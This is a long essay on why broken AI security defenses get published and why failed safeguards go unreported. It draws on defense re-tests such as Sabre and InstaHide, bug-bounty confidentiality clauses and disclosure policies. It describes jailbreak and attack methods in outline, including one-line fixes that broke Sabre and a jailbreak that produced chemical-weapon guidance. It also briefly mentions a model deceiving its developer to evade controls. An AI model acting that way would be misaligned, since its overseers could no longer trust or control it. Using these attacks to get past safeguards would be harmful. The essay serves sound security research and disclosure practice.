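For defenses, the damage from unreported failures also depends on how well authors test their own work. Suppose researchers devise 100 defenses, of which 5 are robust, and publish only the ones that pass their own tests. A weak test and a strong test both pass all 5 robust defenses, but the weak test also passes 40% of the other 95, while the strong test passes only 5% of them.

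| | Weak self-test | Strong self-test |
|---|---|---|
| Robust defenses published | 5 | 5 |
| Other defenses published | 38 | about 5 |
| Total papers | 43 | about 10 |
| Share of papers that are sound | 12% | 51% |
| Failures left unpublished | 57 | about 90 |

The general formula is:

Share of published defenses that are robust = r × s ÷ (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

Here r is the share of all candidates that are robust, s is the chance that a robust defense passes its authors' test, and f is the chance that any other defense passes. For the weak test, this gives 0.05 × 1 ÷ (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.40), or about 12%.

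These inputs are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If 20 of the 100 candidates were robust, 38% of the published defenses would be robust with the weak test and 83% with the strong one. Testing several versions of a defense can lower the share. If a team tests three variants of a bad idea and each has an independent 40% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. With the original number of robust candidates, only about 6% of the published defenses would then be robust.

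The reasoning goes back to a 2005 paper by Ioannidis. As *Dead Science Walking* (2026) recounts, he argued that many published findings will be false under plausible assumptions about prior odds, statistical power and researchers' flexibility. *Why Most Results of Socio-Technical Security User Studies Are False* (2021) applies similar calculations to studies of how people use security tools. It starts from a systematic sample of real papers but has to assume values for bias and for how often the hypotheses are true.

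For AI defenses, f is the number researchers could most easily improve. Some self-tests are limited. *SoK* (2025), a review of defenses against backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model during training), found that researchers typically tested their defenses against one to five attacks, and most used three datasets. But nobody can calculate f from those figures without knowing how many of the untested attacks would have worked.

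Publishing failures and strengthening tests would fix different problems. If the researchers using the weak test also published their 57 failures, other teams could avoid repeating them, but the 38 false successes would still be in print. Switching to the strong test alone would remove most of the false successes, but about 90 of the 95 failures would go unpublished, up from 57.

A complete record of passes and failures wouldn't necessarily show how many defenses are robust, either, because readers also need to know how good the test is. If 43 out of 100 defenses pass, and the test is known to pass 40% of bad defenses, a reader can work out that about 5 are robust. But if the test passes 43% of bad defenses, one would expect the same record even if none were robust.

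Writing a paper about every failure wouldn't make sense either. The 2012 paper notes that trial and error is essential to research, but that publishing all of it would be impossible and uninteresting. Lee also worries that a flood of low-effort failure reports could be worse than the current silence. The failures most worth knowing about are those of plausible methods that were seriously tested.

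### Why authors don't try harder to break their own work

Nicholas Carlini helped break the thirteen defenses re-tested in 2020. In a later essay, *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (Carlini, 2020), he gave three reasons why such defenses kept getting into leading conferences.

One obstacle is that testing a defense properly is hard, especially for people trained in machine learning rather than security. Most of the thirteen teams had attacked their own defenses, but too weakly, often because of gradient masking, as in 2018. Several teams argued at length in their papers that they had avoided this problem, and Carlini says all of them were wrong.

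Conferences also have too few reviewers who can spot the problem. The most recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences, each received between 50 and 100 submissions proposing defenses. If only 5% of 100 submissions went to reviewers who couldn't judge the tests, five defenses would get through without a proper check.

The shortage has probably worsened. Lee reports that submissions to ICLR rose from about 7,000 in 2024 to nearly 20,000 in 2026, and that the company Pangram Labs flagged 21% of the 2026 reviews as entirely AI-generated. Many reviewers therefore seem to be short of time, though an AI-generated review isn't necessarily a bad one.

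The remaining cause is that authors have little to gain from a thorough test. In Carlini's view, someone who spends six months on a defense and then breaks it has nothing to publish, because conferences don't accept negative results. He doesn't think authors set out to run bad tests, but they have limited time, no one requires them to develop a strong attack, and if the attack succeeds, they can't publish the result.

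The reporting rate is even harder to define because an author who never runs a strong attack never finds out that the defense fails, and so has no failure to report. Some of the missing negative results are in researchers' files, but others don't exist because nobody did the experiment.

Carlini's explanation is an experienced insider's judgment, and he offers no survey of authors to support it. Other accounts of machine learning research are consistent with it. *Reproducibility* (2025) lists rejection, the time it takes to write up a failure, a lack of citations, and funders who favor positive results. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) adds that authors who hold back negative results may be responding to what editors want. That makes it difficult to divide the blame between authors and conferences, because papers that are never submitted don't show up as rejections.

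Outsiders could make up for researchers' weak tests of their own defenses, but very few people do this work. In *Why I attack*, Carlini (2024) says he has coauthored more attacks on defenses against adversarial examples than the rest of the community combined. People who break others' defenses can also lose friends. Carlini wrote the essay after a professor whose defenses he had broken criticized him on a public chat server with 15,000 members.

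Researchers also gain little professionally from reporting a broken defense. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *AutoAdvExBench* that researchers don't usually regard breaking a single defense as a contribution, which is why the published re-tests cover eight or more at once. Someone who breaks only one defense may therefore have little to publish, whether the defense is their own or someone else's.

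The same team searched ten years of preprints and found 1,652 papers that might propose defenses against adversarial examples, while re-tests had shown just over thirty published defenses to be ineffective. These numbers can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because the search results include some papers on other subjects and many defenses are minor variants of one another. But outside researchers have probably never tried hard to break most of these defenses.

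Published defenses are often hard to retest. Of 211 distinct defenses with public code, Carlini and colleagues could run only those from 46 papers. Most of the others still failed to run after a few hours of work, typically because they relied on outdated software or lacked instructions. These failures don't show whether the defenses work, but some of the defenses will probably never get a second test as a result.

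### Are critics too hard on defenses?

Zhang (2026) argues in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that the field rewards attacks too readily and holds defenses to a standard few can meet. Researchers can show that a system is vulnerable with one successful attack, perhaps on one version of one model under favorable conditions. To show that a defense works, they have to demonstrate that it holds up across many models, datasets and attackers without making the system much slower or less useful. Zhang calls attack claims "existential" and defense claims "implicitly universal". A defense that helps only in some circumstances therefore looks incomplete, so researchers have little reason to propose one and be honest about its limits.

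To show that the literature leans toward attacks, Zhang classified the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defenses, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. With duplicates included, the ratio was 1.4 to 1. It depends heavily on which reviews are included. Leaving out one review of attacks on models whose inner workings are hidden, which cites 172 attack papers and 5 defense papers, would lower it to 1.1. Leaving out one on mathematically certified defenses instead would raise it to 1.9. Zhang acknowledges that the counts reflect what the reviewers chose to cite and may not match the field's total output.

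Even an imbalance wouldn't prove that the incentives are wrong. Zhang accepts that in newer areas, researchers may need to understand how systems fail before they can protect them. Companies may also have working defenses that they keep private, so the public record could make protection look scarcer than it is.

Carlini wants defenses tested harder and Zhang wants the field to encourage more defenses, but both see value in limited ones. In the 2020 essay, Carlini complains that good papers with a narrow threat model get rejected because reviewers expect a defense to work under every threat model and with very high accuracy. He thinks nearly any paper that claims this is wrong. If he's right, reviewers are rejecting honest papers for claiming too little and accepting some whose broader claims are false.

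The asymmetry Zhang describes is partly a matter of logic, because one successful attack refutes a claim that no attacker within a certain threat model can succeed. But authors can choose how much to claim. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends stating a specific accuracy, a maximum change to the image and the attacker's level of access. It also re-tested every defense under the threat model that the defense's own authors had defined, so unreasonable demands from critics don't explain the failures it found.

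Zhang and Carlini also seem to disagree about how easy it is to publish an attack. Zhang says one new failure is often enough for a paper, while Carlini and his coauthors say breaking one defense usually isn't. Both can be right, because Zhang's count of attack papers includes attacks on systems with no defense. Researchers can produce many of these and still re-test very few defenses.

The two complaints also concern different conferences. In Zhang's data, security conferences have 189 attack papers and 90 defense papers, and the ratio of attack to defense papers is even higher at three computer vision conferences. Defense papers outnumber attack papers at NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, the conferences that worried Carlini.

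Reviewers face a tradeoff in deciding how demanding to be. In the worked example above, the strong test cut the number of published defenses from 43 to about 10. Zhang's ratio would then shift further toward attacks, even though the field would have the same five robust defenses and far fewer false ones. But the example treats every defense as either robust or worthless. A reviewer who did the same would reject an inexpensive filter that stops most careless attackers, and users would lose that protection.

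Accepting narrower claims could ease both complaints. Nobody has tested whether this would lead to more honest evaluations, and Zhang leaves the choice of remedy open. But the change would remove the penalty Carlini described. An author who broke their own defense under a broad threat model could report the attack, narrow the claim to what survived, and still have a paper. The author would have to report the break, because quietly choosing a threat model that the defense passes would also hide a failure.

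## What keeps companies from publishing failed safeguards, and when is silence justified?

Companies publish far more about what their models can do than about whether their safeguards work. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 items of information that a company could publish about itself and its main model. Seven of the items concern testing and safeguards.

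| What the company made public | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Tests of the model's capabilities | 12 |
| A list of the safeguards added in the later stages of training | 8 |
| Which safeguard addresses which risk | 5 |
| The outside parties it hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Risk tests done before release, with results published at release | 4 |
| An evaluation of how well the safeguards work | 3 |
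| Code and prompts for repeating that evaluation | 0 |

The three companies that published evaluations of their safeguards were Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. A company earns that point whether or not its evaluation reports any failures, so even these three may have left out safeguards that did badly.

The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of the drop comes from changes to the test, because Wan and colleagues kept only nine items unchanged and made several others stricter. The 2025 scores describe models from the first half of that year, and some companies may have published more since.

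Products built on these models come with even less information. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used AI agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They found no internal safety results for 25 and no information on third-party testing for 23. They could document outside testing for only three agents, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. HubSpot named the firm that tested its Breeze agents by trying to break into them, but did not publish the method or the results.

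A product marked "No information" may still have been tested. Staufer and colleagues looked only for information specific to the agent, so a product could count as undocumented even if its underlying model had a detailed system card. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments.

Some companies disclose much more than others, which suggests that silence is partly a choice. IBM scored 95 on the transparency index, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The three highest-scoring companies all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more disclosure because they take on a model's risks when they build on it. But the sample is small, and Amazon, which they put in the same group, scored only 39.

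Companies can also publish information too late for it to be of much use. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes how a company built and tested a model, and published a six-page card three weeks later. Google had promised at an international summit to report its risk assessments publicly, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). In early April, a spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). Users had no model card to check the testing claim against until Google published one.

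### Internal review

Company researchers usually need their employer's permission to publish. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing seven current and former Google DeepMind research scientists, that the company had made permission harder to get. The new rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing.

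Most of this concerns trade secrets, which have little to do with failed safeguards. But in Ars Technica's *DeepMind is holding back release of AI research* (2025), three former researchers said DeepMind was also very reluctant to release papers that made Gemini look worse than its rivals. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that the company stopped some papers altogether, including unflattering comparisons with competitors. DeepMind reportedly also blocked work on vulnerabilities in other companies' systems, including ChatGPT, to avoid appearing "hostile".

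DeepMind said its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company told the *Financial Times* that it doesn't block papers on security vulnerabilities and routinely publishes them once the affected company has had a chance to fix the flaw.

Outsiders can't settle this, because the accusations come from unnamed people and nobody has published a list of the blocked papers. The rules didn't stop every unflattering result. Nasr and colleagues, a team that included DeepMind researchers, re-tested defenses later in 2025 and reported poor results for Google's own filter and for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That paper had authors from three competing companies and criticized defenses from many sources, which may have made it easier to approve than a paper about Gemini alone.

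Even an embargo that ends on schedule can do damage. Six months is long enough for a company to replace a model, so customers may learn about a weakness only after they have stopped using the product. Carlini once gave OpenAI 90 days, about half as long, to fix a flaw in ChatGPT. That delay was meant to protect users, while DeepMind's embargo was reportedly meant to protect a competitive edge.

### Contracts and terms of service

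Outside testers don't need a company's permission to publish unless they have signed an agreement that requires it. Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and some of these require a confidentiality agreement.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer five questions about dangerous biology. Its confidentiality agreement covered all prompts, responses, findings and communications. OpenAI has since opened the program to rolling applications and moved it to GPT-5.6, but its *Bio bug bounty* still requires accepted applicants to sign such an agreement.

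Anthropic's program for weapons-related jailbreaks has similar terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, quote a clause that forbids participants from revealing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express consent". A company has a good reason to keep an attack secret while it still works, but this clause still applies after the company fixes the vulnerability. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also find it unclear whether a tester whose jailbreak works on several companies' models may warn the other companies.

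Both writers have a stake in the dispute. Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind the leaderboard described earlier. Developers hire FAR.AI to test their models. But anyone can check the contract terms the writers quote, and OpenAI's own pages confirm the terms attributed to OpenAI.

Confidential bounties let a company choose which results to publish. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours on the model without finding a universal jailbreak (Insurance Journal, 2026). The announcement was useful, and FAR.AI's later test found no universal jailbreak either. But if a tester had found one under the terms quoted above, Anthropic could have fixed the problem without disclosing it. Readers can't judge how impressive a clean result is without knowing how many other bounties led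 to a successful jailbreak.

It is harder to say how common such terms are. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) collected the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies for *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a study for the 2026 USENIX Security conference. Of these companies, 96 had no public channel for reporting a flaw, and 48 mentioned AI flaws in their policies. About half of the policies had a section on disclosure or on prohibited actions, but such sections can hold anything from a request for patience to a permanent ban, so the figures don't show how many companies demand silence. Ten companies ran private programs whose scope only invited researchers could see.

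The study is more informative about which flaws companies accept reports of. Of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks, only three accepted reports of them, while 10 policies accepted reports of prompt injections and four refused them. The difference arises because a prompt injection can harm a customer, while a jailbreak, in Google's words, only "impacts a user's own session". Google also argued that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible, and OpenAI argued that flaws in a model's behavior can't be fixed one at a time like ordinary bugs.

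These refusals don't stop anyone from publishing, but they leave testers without legal protection. A safe harbor clause promises not to sue or ban people who test a system in good faith. Piao and colleagues found such a clause in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and in 18% of the rest. That is about 54 companies, or one in five of the whole sample. Even at those companies, the promise may not cover jailbreaks if the policy lists them as out of scope.

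Terms of service add to the risk. Testing safeguards requires trying to get harmful output from a model, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out breaks developers' usage policies. They don't cite a lawsuit against anyone for this. Losing an account is the more immediate danger, and the chatbot companies suspended accounts during the GAO's covert test. Such a loss is harder on a student than on a government agency.

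Some testers who report a jailbreak privately get no response. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He used the address that the company's bounty program gives for problems with its models, but received only an automated reply. An unanswered email like this explains why a tester might give up on private channels and post the attack online, though one case doesn't show how xAI treats reports in general.

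### Liability and reputation

If a company records a safeguard's failure, someone may later use that record against it in court. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a record of known risks could help plaintiffs prove negligence. Wan and colleagues give the same reason why companies in their index disclose more about capability tests, which help sell a product, than about risk tests, which may invite lawsuits.

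Fear of liability is a plausible motive, but there is little direct evidence that it has led a company to hide any particular failure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that this fear may explain why companies ignore jailbreak reports, though they allow that safety teams may just be understaffed or disorganized. They also point to OpenAI's support, since withdrawn, for a bill limiting developers' liability for mass harm. That support shows that the company worried about lawsuits, but not that it hid anything as a result. Companies with less to fear from lawsuits might also be more willing to admit failures.

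Ignoring reports is also legally risky. If someone later uses the same jailbreak to cause harm, an unanswered email reporting it is evidence that the company was warned. Which risk is greater will depend on how courts rule.

Companies also grade the reports they receive, often against criteria they don't publish. Gleave writes that companies have disputed the severity of findings by FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, and have set their own schedules for fixing them. A company that advertises its resistance to outside testers has a reason to call a successful attack minor, and the testers have their own reasons to call it serious, so it makes sense for a third party to do the grading.

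### The case for silence

Publishing a flaw before the company fixes it can help people exploit it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want much more disclosure, agree that testers shouldn't post a powerful weapons-related jailbreak on social media. They report that Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group, has been training members to jailbreak AI models for help with weapons and attack plans.

Whether a delay helps depends on how many attackers already know about the flaw, how many more would learn of it, and what the people at risk could do with a warning. Suppose a flaw leads to 2 harmful uses a day while only a few attackers know about it, and 20 a day once it is public. If the company needs 30 days to fix it, there would be 60 harmful uses before the fix if the company waits to publish, and 600 if it publishes immediately.

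If a public warning let the people at risk prevent 95% of the harm, perhaps by switching off a feature, publishing immediately would lead to one harmful use a day, or 30 in total, half as many as waiting would.

The company's speed matters too. If it knows that nobody will ever publish the flaw, it may take 300 days to fix it instead of 30. Even kept secret, the flaw would then lead to 600 harmful uses, as many as immediate publication would have caused without any protective steps. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why keeping a flaw secret until a deadline can be safer than publishing it immediately or never.

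Computer security settled on this compromise, called coordinated disclosure, long ago. A researcher reports a flaw privately, the company gets a limited time to fix it, and the researcher then publishes. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has handled such reports since 1988, including those about flaws that affect many companies. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out the company's principles for disclosing flaws that its AI tools find in other people's software.

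### Which flaws can wait

Carlini's rule is that the easier a flaw is to patch, the more time researchers should give the system's owners before publishing. If nobody can patch it, researchers should publish quickly, because delay only lets more people come to rely on something broken.

In one of his own cases, he found a way to recover training data from ChatGPT and gave OpenAI 90 days before publishing because the company could change the service. He also helped show that an attacker could corrupt image models' training datasets for under $100 by buying expired web addresses that the datasets still pointed to. His team first told the datasets' owners, who added checks. The team then published the finding because others would make the same mistake if they didn't know about it.

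Carlini publishes as soon as he can when he breaks an encryption scheme meant to keep training data private, because anyone who has downloaded a dataset released under that scheme can read it forever. He says the same of Glaze, a tool meant to protect artists' images from AI training. When he began attacking machine learning defenses in 2018, hardly anyone was using them, so a delay would have protected nobody. He told the designers only so that they could check his papers for errors.

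The same reasoning sorts most of the safeguards discussed so far.

| What failed | Can the maker fix it? | Can the people at risk use a warning? | What the rule suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter on a company's own chatbot | Usually, for everyone at once | Sometimes | Tell the company, publish after a deadline |
| A defense in a paper, not yet in use | There is nothing to patch | Yes, by not adopting it | Publish immediately |
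| Protection on files already released | No | Yes, by not releasing more | Publish immediately |
| A safeguard against a general kind of attack, such as prompt injection | Only particular cases | Yes, by limiting what an agent can do | Get the known cases fixed, then publish |
| A weapons safeguard on a model anyone can download | No, since copies are already out | Hardly | No clear answer |

The last case is the hardest. Carlini argues for publishing unpatchable flaws because users can then stop relying on the broken system. But the likely victims of a weapon aren't users of the model, so publishing the attack would help the attacker and do almost nothing to protect those victims. Carlini himself says that patchability is only one consideration, and that a researcher might withhold an attack that would get someone killed.

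He once ignored the second half of his rule for a similar reason. As a student at Berkeley, he found a flaw in the university's enrollment system that let him change other students' records. It would have been easy to patch, but the people who built the system had left. Students had no alternative and no other university was going to adopt it, so a warning would have been useless, and he kept quiet for four years. Whether the people at risk can respond seems to matter at least as much as whether a patch is available.

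Another difficulty with jailbreaks of commercial chatbots is that companies and testers disagree about whether they can be fixed. Google says the problem needs long-term work across many disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a company block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If they are right, the company deserves time to make the fix. If Google is right, waiting for a patch is a weak reason for secrecy, and the company would have to argue that the output itself is too dangerous. That argument works for weapons, but weapons are only a small part of what chatbots refuse to help with.

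A tester can also report a failure without giving away the attack, as the GAO did in its report on the four chatbots. Nobody could repeat the attacks from that report, but it didn't name the chatbot behind each plan, so buyers couldn't use it to choose the safest one. FAR.AI named the models and estimated what an attack on each would cost. This could steer attackers toward the weakest model, but attacking that model was so cheap that a determined attacker could have identified it without FAR.AI's estimates.

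Safety therefore justifies keeping the attack method secret until there is a fix, and perhaps indefinitely for weapons. It rarely justifies hiding that a safeguard failed, how often it failed, or whether the company has fixed it. An exception would be a failure so specific that announcing it gives away the method. The bounty contracts quoted earlier don't distinguish between the method and the fact that a safeguard failed.

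### Who has adopted what

In 2024 Longpre, Kapoor and other researchers proposed a safe harbor for AI testing. Developers would promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts for breaking the terms of service. In January 2026 HackerOne, which hosts bounty programs, released a framework that companies can adopt for the same purpose.

Adoption is hard to measure because a general clause may or may not cover tests of a model's behavior. Seven items in the transparency index cover what companies do after release, including bounties, safe harbor and reports of misuse. On average, companies earned 43% of the points for these items. Only IBM earned all of them, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI earned none.

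A safe harbor protects the tester but doesn't require the company to publish anything. The 2026 proposals from Barton-Cooper and Gleave go further. Confidentiality agreements could cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but testers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Testers could always inform governments and other affected companies. Developers would also publish their grading criteria, let an independent expert hear appeals, and accept reports all year.

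In the longer run, they want an independent clearinghouse to take in jailbreak reports, grade them, notify every affected company, and publish the number of reports and how quickly each developer fixed the jailbreaks. This would give the public its first regular count of failed safeguards in commercial models. The count would still miss failures that companies found themselves, unless companies had to report those too.

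The largest developers differ widely in what they accept.

| Developer | Channel for jailbreaks, August 2026 | May the tester publish? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyberattacks (Fable 5) | Open to anyone, unpaid | Yes, after agreeing on the timing |
| Anthropic, weapons | Paid, for accepted applicants | Only with the company's consent |
| OpenAI, weapons | Paid, for accepted applicants | Only with the company's consent |
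| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons in the product; excluded from its disclosure program | No agreement to sign |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | An email address; excluded from its bounty | No agreement to sign |
| Meta | Excluded from its disclosure program | No agreement to sign |

Anthropic's program for testing its cyberattack safeguards comes closest to what Barton-Cooper and Gleave want. Testers sign no confidentiality agreement and may report the same jailbreak to other companies. Anthropic set up the program after the US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 within days of its launch over an alleged cyber jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure explains why this program is much more open than the one for weapons.

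That is probably part of the explanation, but the two risks also differ. Publishing a cyber jailbreak can help defenders find and fix the weaknesses it exposes in their software. Defenders have no comparable way to protect people from a biological weapon. This could justify stricter secrecy about prompts and outputs, but it doesn't explain why testers can't reveal that a jailbreak existed after the company has fixed it.

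Companies have also begun to work on common grading. Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks and asked for comments. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and Quartz (2026) lists four things to score:

- how much capability the jailbreak adds
- how wide a range of tasks it affects
- how easily someone could turn it into a weapon
- how easy it is to discover

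Under the draft, a jailbreak is severe only if it gives an attacker more than is already widely available, or greatly reduces the skill, time or resources needed. Anthropic's example, as described by SecurityBrief UK, is the Log4Shell software flaw. A model that found Log4Shell before anyone knew about it would have helped attackers a great deal, but one that finds it today adds nothing, because ordinary scanners can find it too.

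This is a sensible way to decide what to fix first, but it measures how dangerous a jailbreak is, not whether the safeguard worked. A jailbreak could get past a filter every time and still score low because the information is easy to find elsewhere. A company that published only its severe jailbreaks would leave out many such failures. The GAO's attack plans might qualify as severe because of the time they saved, even though nothing in them was new.

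Parts of a clearinghouse already exist. In July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center. The tool is at an early stage and depends on companies choosing to respond. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have an agreement to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave had to ask for figures on how much the companies use it.

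### Legal duties

Two laws require AI developers to report some failures to the authorities. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state agency.

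Both laws define an incident mainly by the harm that results. They would usually not cover a jailbreak that a tester reports when nobody has been hurt, or a safeguard that a company tried and abandoned before launch. California's law does cover one kind of failure without injury, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

The reports also go to officials first. Wan and colleagues note that the AI Act requires little public disclosure. Its accompanying code of practice only encourages companies to consider publishing what they document, and seven of the 13 companies in the index had fully signed it. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes a wider trend in which both voluntary commitments and recent laws favor private disclosure.

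Reporting a failure privately to a regulator is still better than an agreement that hides it from the regulator too, because the regulator can demand a fix without telling attackers how to exploit the failure. But customers choosing a product and researchers designing the next safeguard also need to know what failed, and neither law gives them a general right to find out.

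## What happens to a published defense after it is broken?

An outsider who breaks a published defense can release code that demonstrates the break, but the original paper usually stays in print with no warning. Its authors decide whether to accept the break, change the defense, narrow their claims or do nothing. One of the best-documented examples is Sabre, a defense that Nicholas Carlini broke four times in 2024 while its authors kept revising it.

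### Two impossible results

*Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) proposed filtering each input to remove an attacker's changes, then reconstructing it with a neural network before classifying it. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), one of the top computer security conferences, accepted the paper. Carlini argued in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* that reviewers with enough time and expertise could have rejected it from its own figures.

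One figure concerns MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. Sabre supposedly labeled over 60% of the pictures correctly even when an attacker could change every pixel's brightness by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Carlini's technical paper on the attack, *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), includes a higher reading of about 93%, made with GPT-4. Both numbers are impossible, because no classifier can label more than about 10% of the pictures correctly under those conditions.

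The attacker can raise a black pixel to 0.5, lower a white one to 0.5, and bring any other pixel to 0.5 with a smaller change. This turns every picture into the same solid grey square without exceeding the limit, so the classifier can't tell which digit each one used to be. If it always answers "3", it is right only about the pictures that showed a 3, which are one in ten if all the digits are equally common.

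Answering at random doesn't help. Let p be the share of pictures that show a particular digit, and q the probability that the classifier gives that digit as its answer to a grey square. Then:

Accuracy on grey squares = p₀q₀ + p₁q₁ + … + p₉q₉

The ten values of q add up to 1, so this sum is a weighted average of the ten values of p and can't exceed the largest of them. If every p is 10%, the accuracy is exactly 10%. No defense can raise it above that, because the attacker can always use the grey square, and a different attack might lower it further.

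The proof doesn't work at 0.3, the limit that most MNIST papers use. At that limit, a black pixel can get no brighter than 0.3 and a white one no darker than 0.7, so the digit remains visible. The strongest papers claim about 95% accuracy there, which the arithmetic doesn't rule out.

The other suspicious result came from a speech dataset, where Sabre's reported accuracy was about 84% on unaltered recordings and between 91% and 95% under attack. Diallo and Patras explained that their defense removes noise, which makes the model more accurate. Even if their explanation is right, they tested Sabre against an attack weaker than no attack. An attacker could cause about 16 errors per 100 recordings by leaving them unaltered, while the attack they tested caused between 5 and 9.

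The same conference had accepted a similar paper the year before. The defense's designers claimed that attackers succeeded only about 30% of the time when they could change each pixel by up to 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes of up to 1 are already enough to turn any picture into any other.

### Four versions of one defense

Carlini examined Sabre's code and found a bug in the evaluation. The test attack used a rough approximation of the gradient for part of the defense when it could have used the real gradient. After he corrected one line, Sabre's accuracy under attack fell to 0%.

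Diallo and Patras replied that their released code was incomplete, and they published a new version. It included a component that rounds pixel values, which their paper hadn't described. Rounding hides the gradient much as thermometer encoding does. This time the test attack lacked the approximation it needed, so the evaluation again made the defense look strong. Carlini changed one line and broke the defense again.

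The authors said they had left the component out of the paper because it wasn't fundamental to the method and conference papers have limited space. Carlini objected that this can't excuse the omission. Either Sabre doesn't need the component and the first break stands, or Sabre does need it and the paper left out something essential. The authors' explanation would be reasonable for a detail that only made the code run faster, but they had offered this component as the answer to an attack that reduced accuracy to zero.

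After the second break, they said the new version also needed an adjustment to work on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. Carlini emailed them six times over six weeks asking for the code or a description of the change, and received neither. He then asked the conference's program chairs for help, but he learned nothing new from several exchanges with them. On May 6, 2024, two weeks before the conference, he published his account.

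The authors sent the missing code about three weeks later. It changed about 300 lines, again without documentation in the paper, and Carlini broke it by disabling one line. The July revision of *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* covers a fourth release and a fourth break, which the defense's authors declined to check.

Most of the public account of this exchange comes from Carlini, who was openly frustrated by the end of it. But he included the authors' reply in his paper, anyone can rerun his attacks on the code, and the proof about grey squares doesn't depend on his account.

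None of this seems to have changed the published paper. In November 2025, Sabre's entry in dblp, a bibliography of computer science research, showed no correction or withdrawal, though a bibliography can miss a publisher's notice. It's unclear how many later papers cite Sabre as a working defense. In June 2026, a website that lists conference talks still carried a machine-written review that called Sabre "genuinely impactful" and didn't mention the breaks. Someone who looks up Sabre may well find that review before Carlini's paper, though it isn't evidence of what researchers think.

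### How other authors responded

Nearly all the teams whose defenses failed in the 2020 re-test accepted the breaks. Tramèr and colleagues had contacted all thirteen teams before submitting the paper and offered to share code or altered images so the teams could check the results. They also wrote that they weren't dismissing the techniques behind the defenses, some of which might improve robustness in another form. That probably made the breaks easier to accept. But someone who reads only the original paper won't see an email acknowledging the break.

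Huang, Song and colleagues accepted that attackers had solved their InstaHide challenge but disputed what this meant. *InstaHide* (2020) proposed a way to train a model on private images, such as medical scans, without revealing them. The method mixes each private image with several others, then randomly flips the signs of the pixel values, which run from −1 to 1. The team later released *InstaHide Challenge*, a set of 5,000 encrypted images made from 100 private ones, and invited others to recover the originals. Carlini and several coauthors solved it within about a week.

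Flipping the signs protects very little. If three pixels have values of 0.2, −0.7 and 0.4, anyone who sees the encrypted version can read off 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4, so the flipping hides only which values were negative. Privacy therefore depends on the mixing, and the main attack could undo enough of it to recover recognizable images. A second attack exploited a weak random number generator in the challenge's code to work out which signs had been flipped. Carlini estimated that the main attack cost less than $20 in rented computing time.

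Carlini's team sent the InstaHide team a draft on November 3, 2020. About a month later, Bell Labs awarded InstaHide second place in its annual prize, worth $50,000. In *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place* (2020), Carlini called the award "a grave error" and complained that the InstaHide team hadn't withdrawn its entry. Two days later he added a correction saying the team had told him that it had disclosed the attack to the prize committee. Both the team and the committee had therefore failed to act on the break. According to Carlini, the Bell Labs researcher who presented the award said he didn't understand how InstaHide was secure, but that "it works nonetheless".

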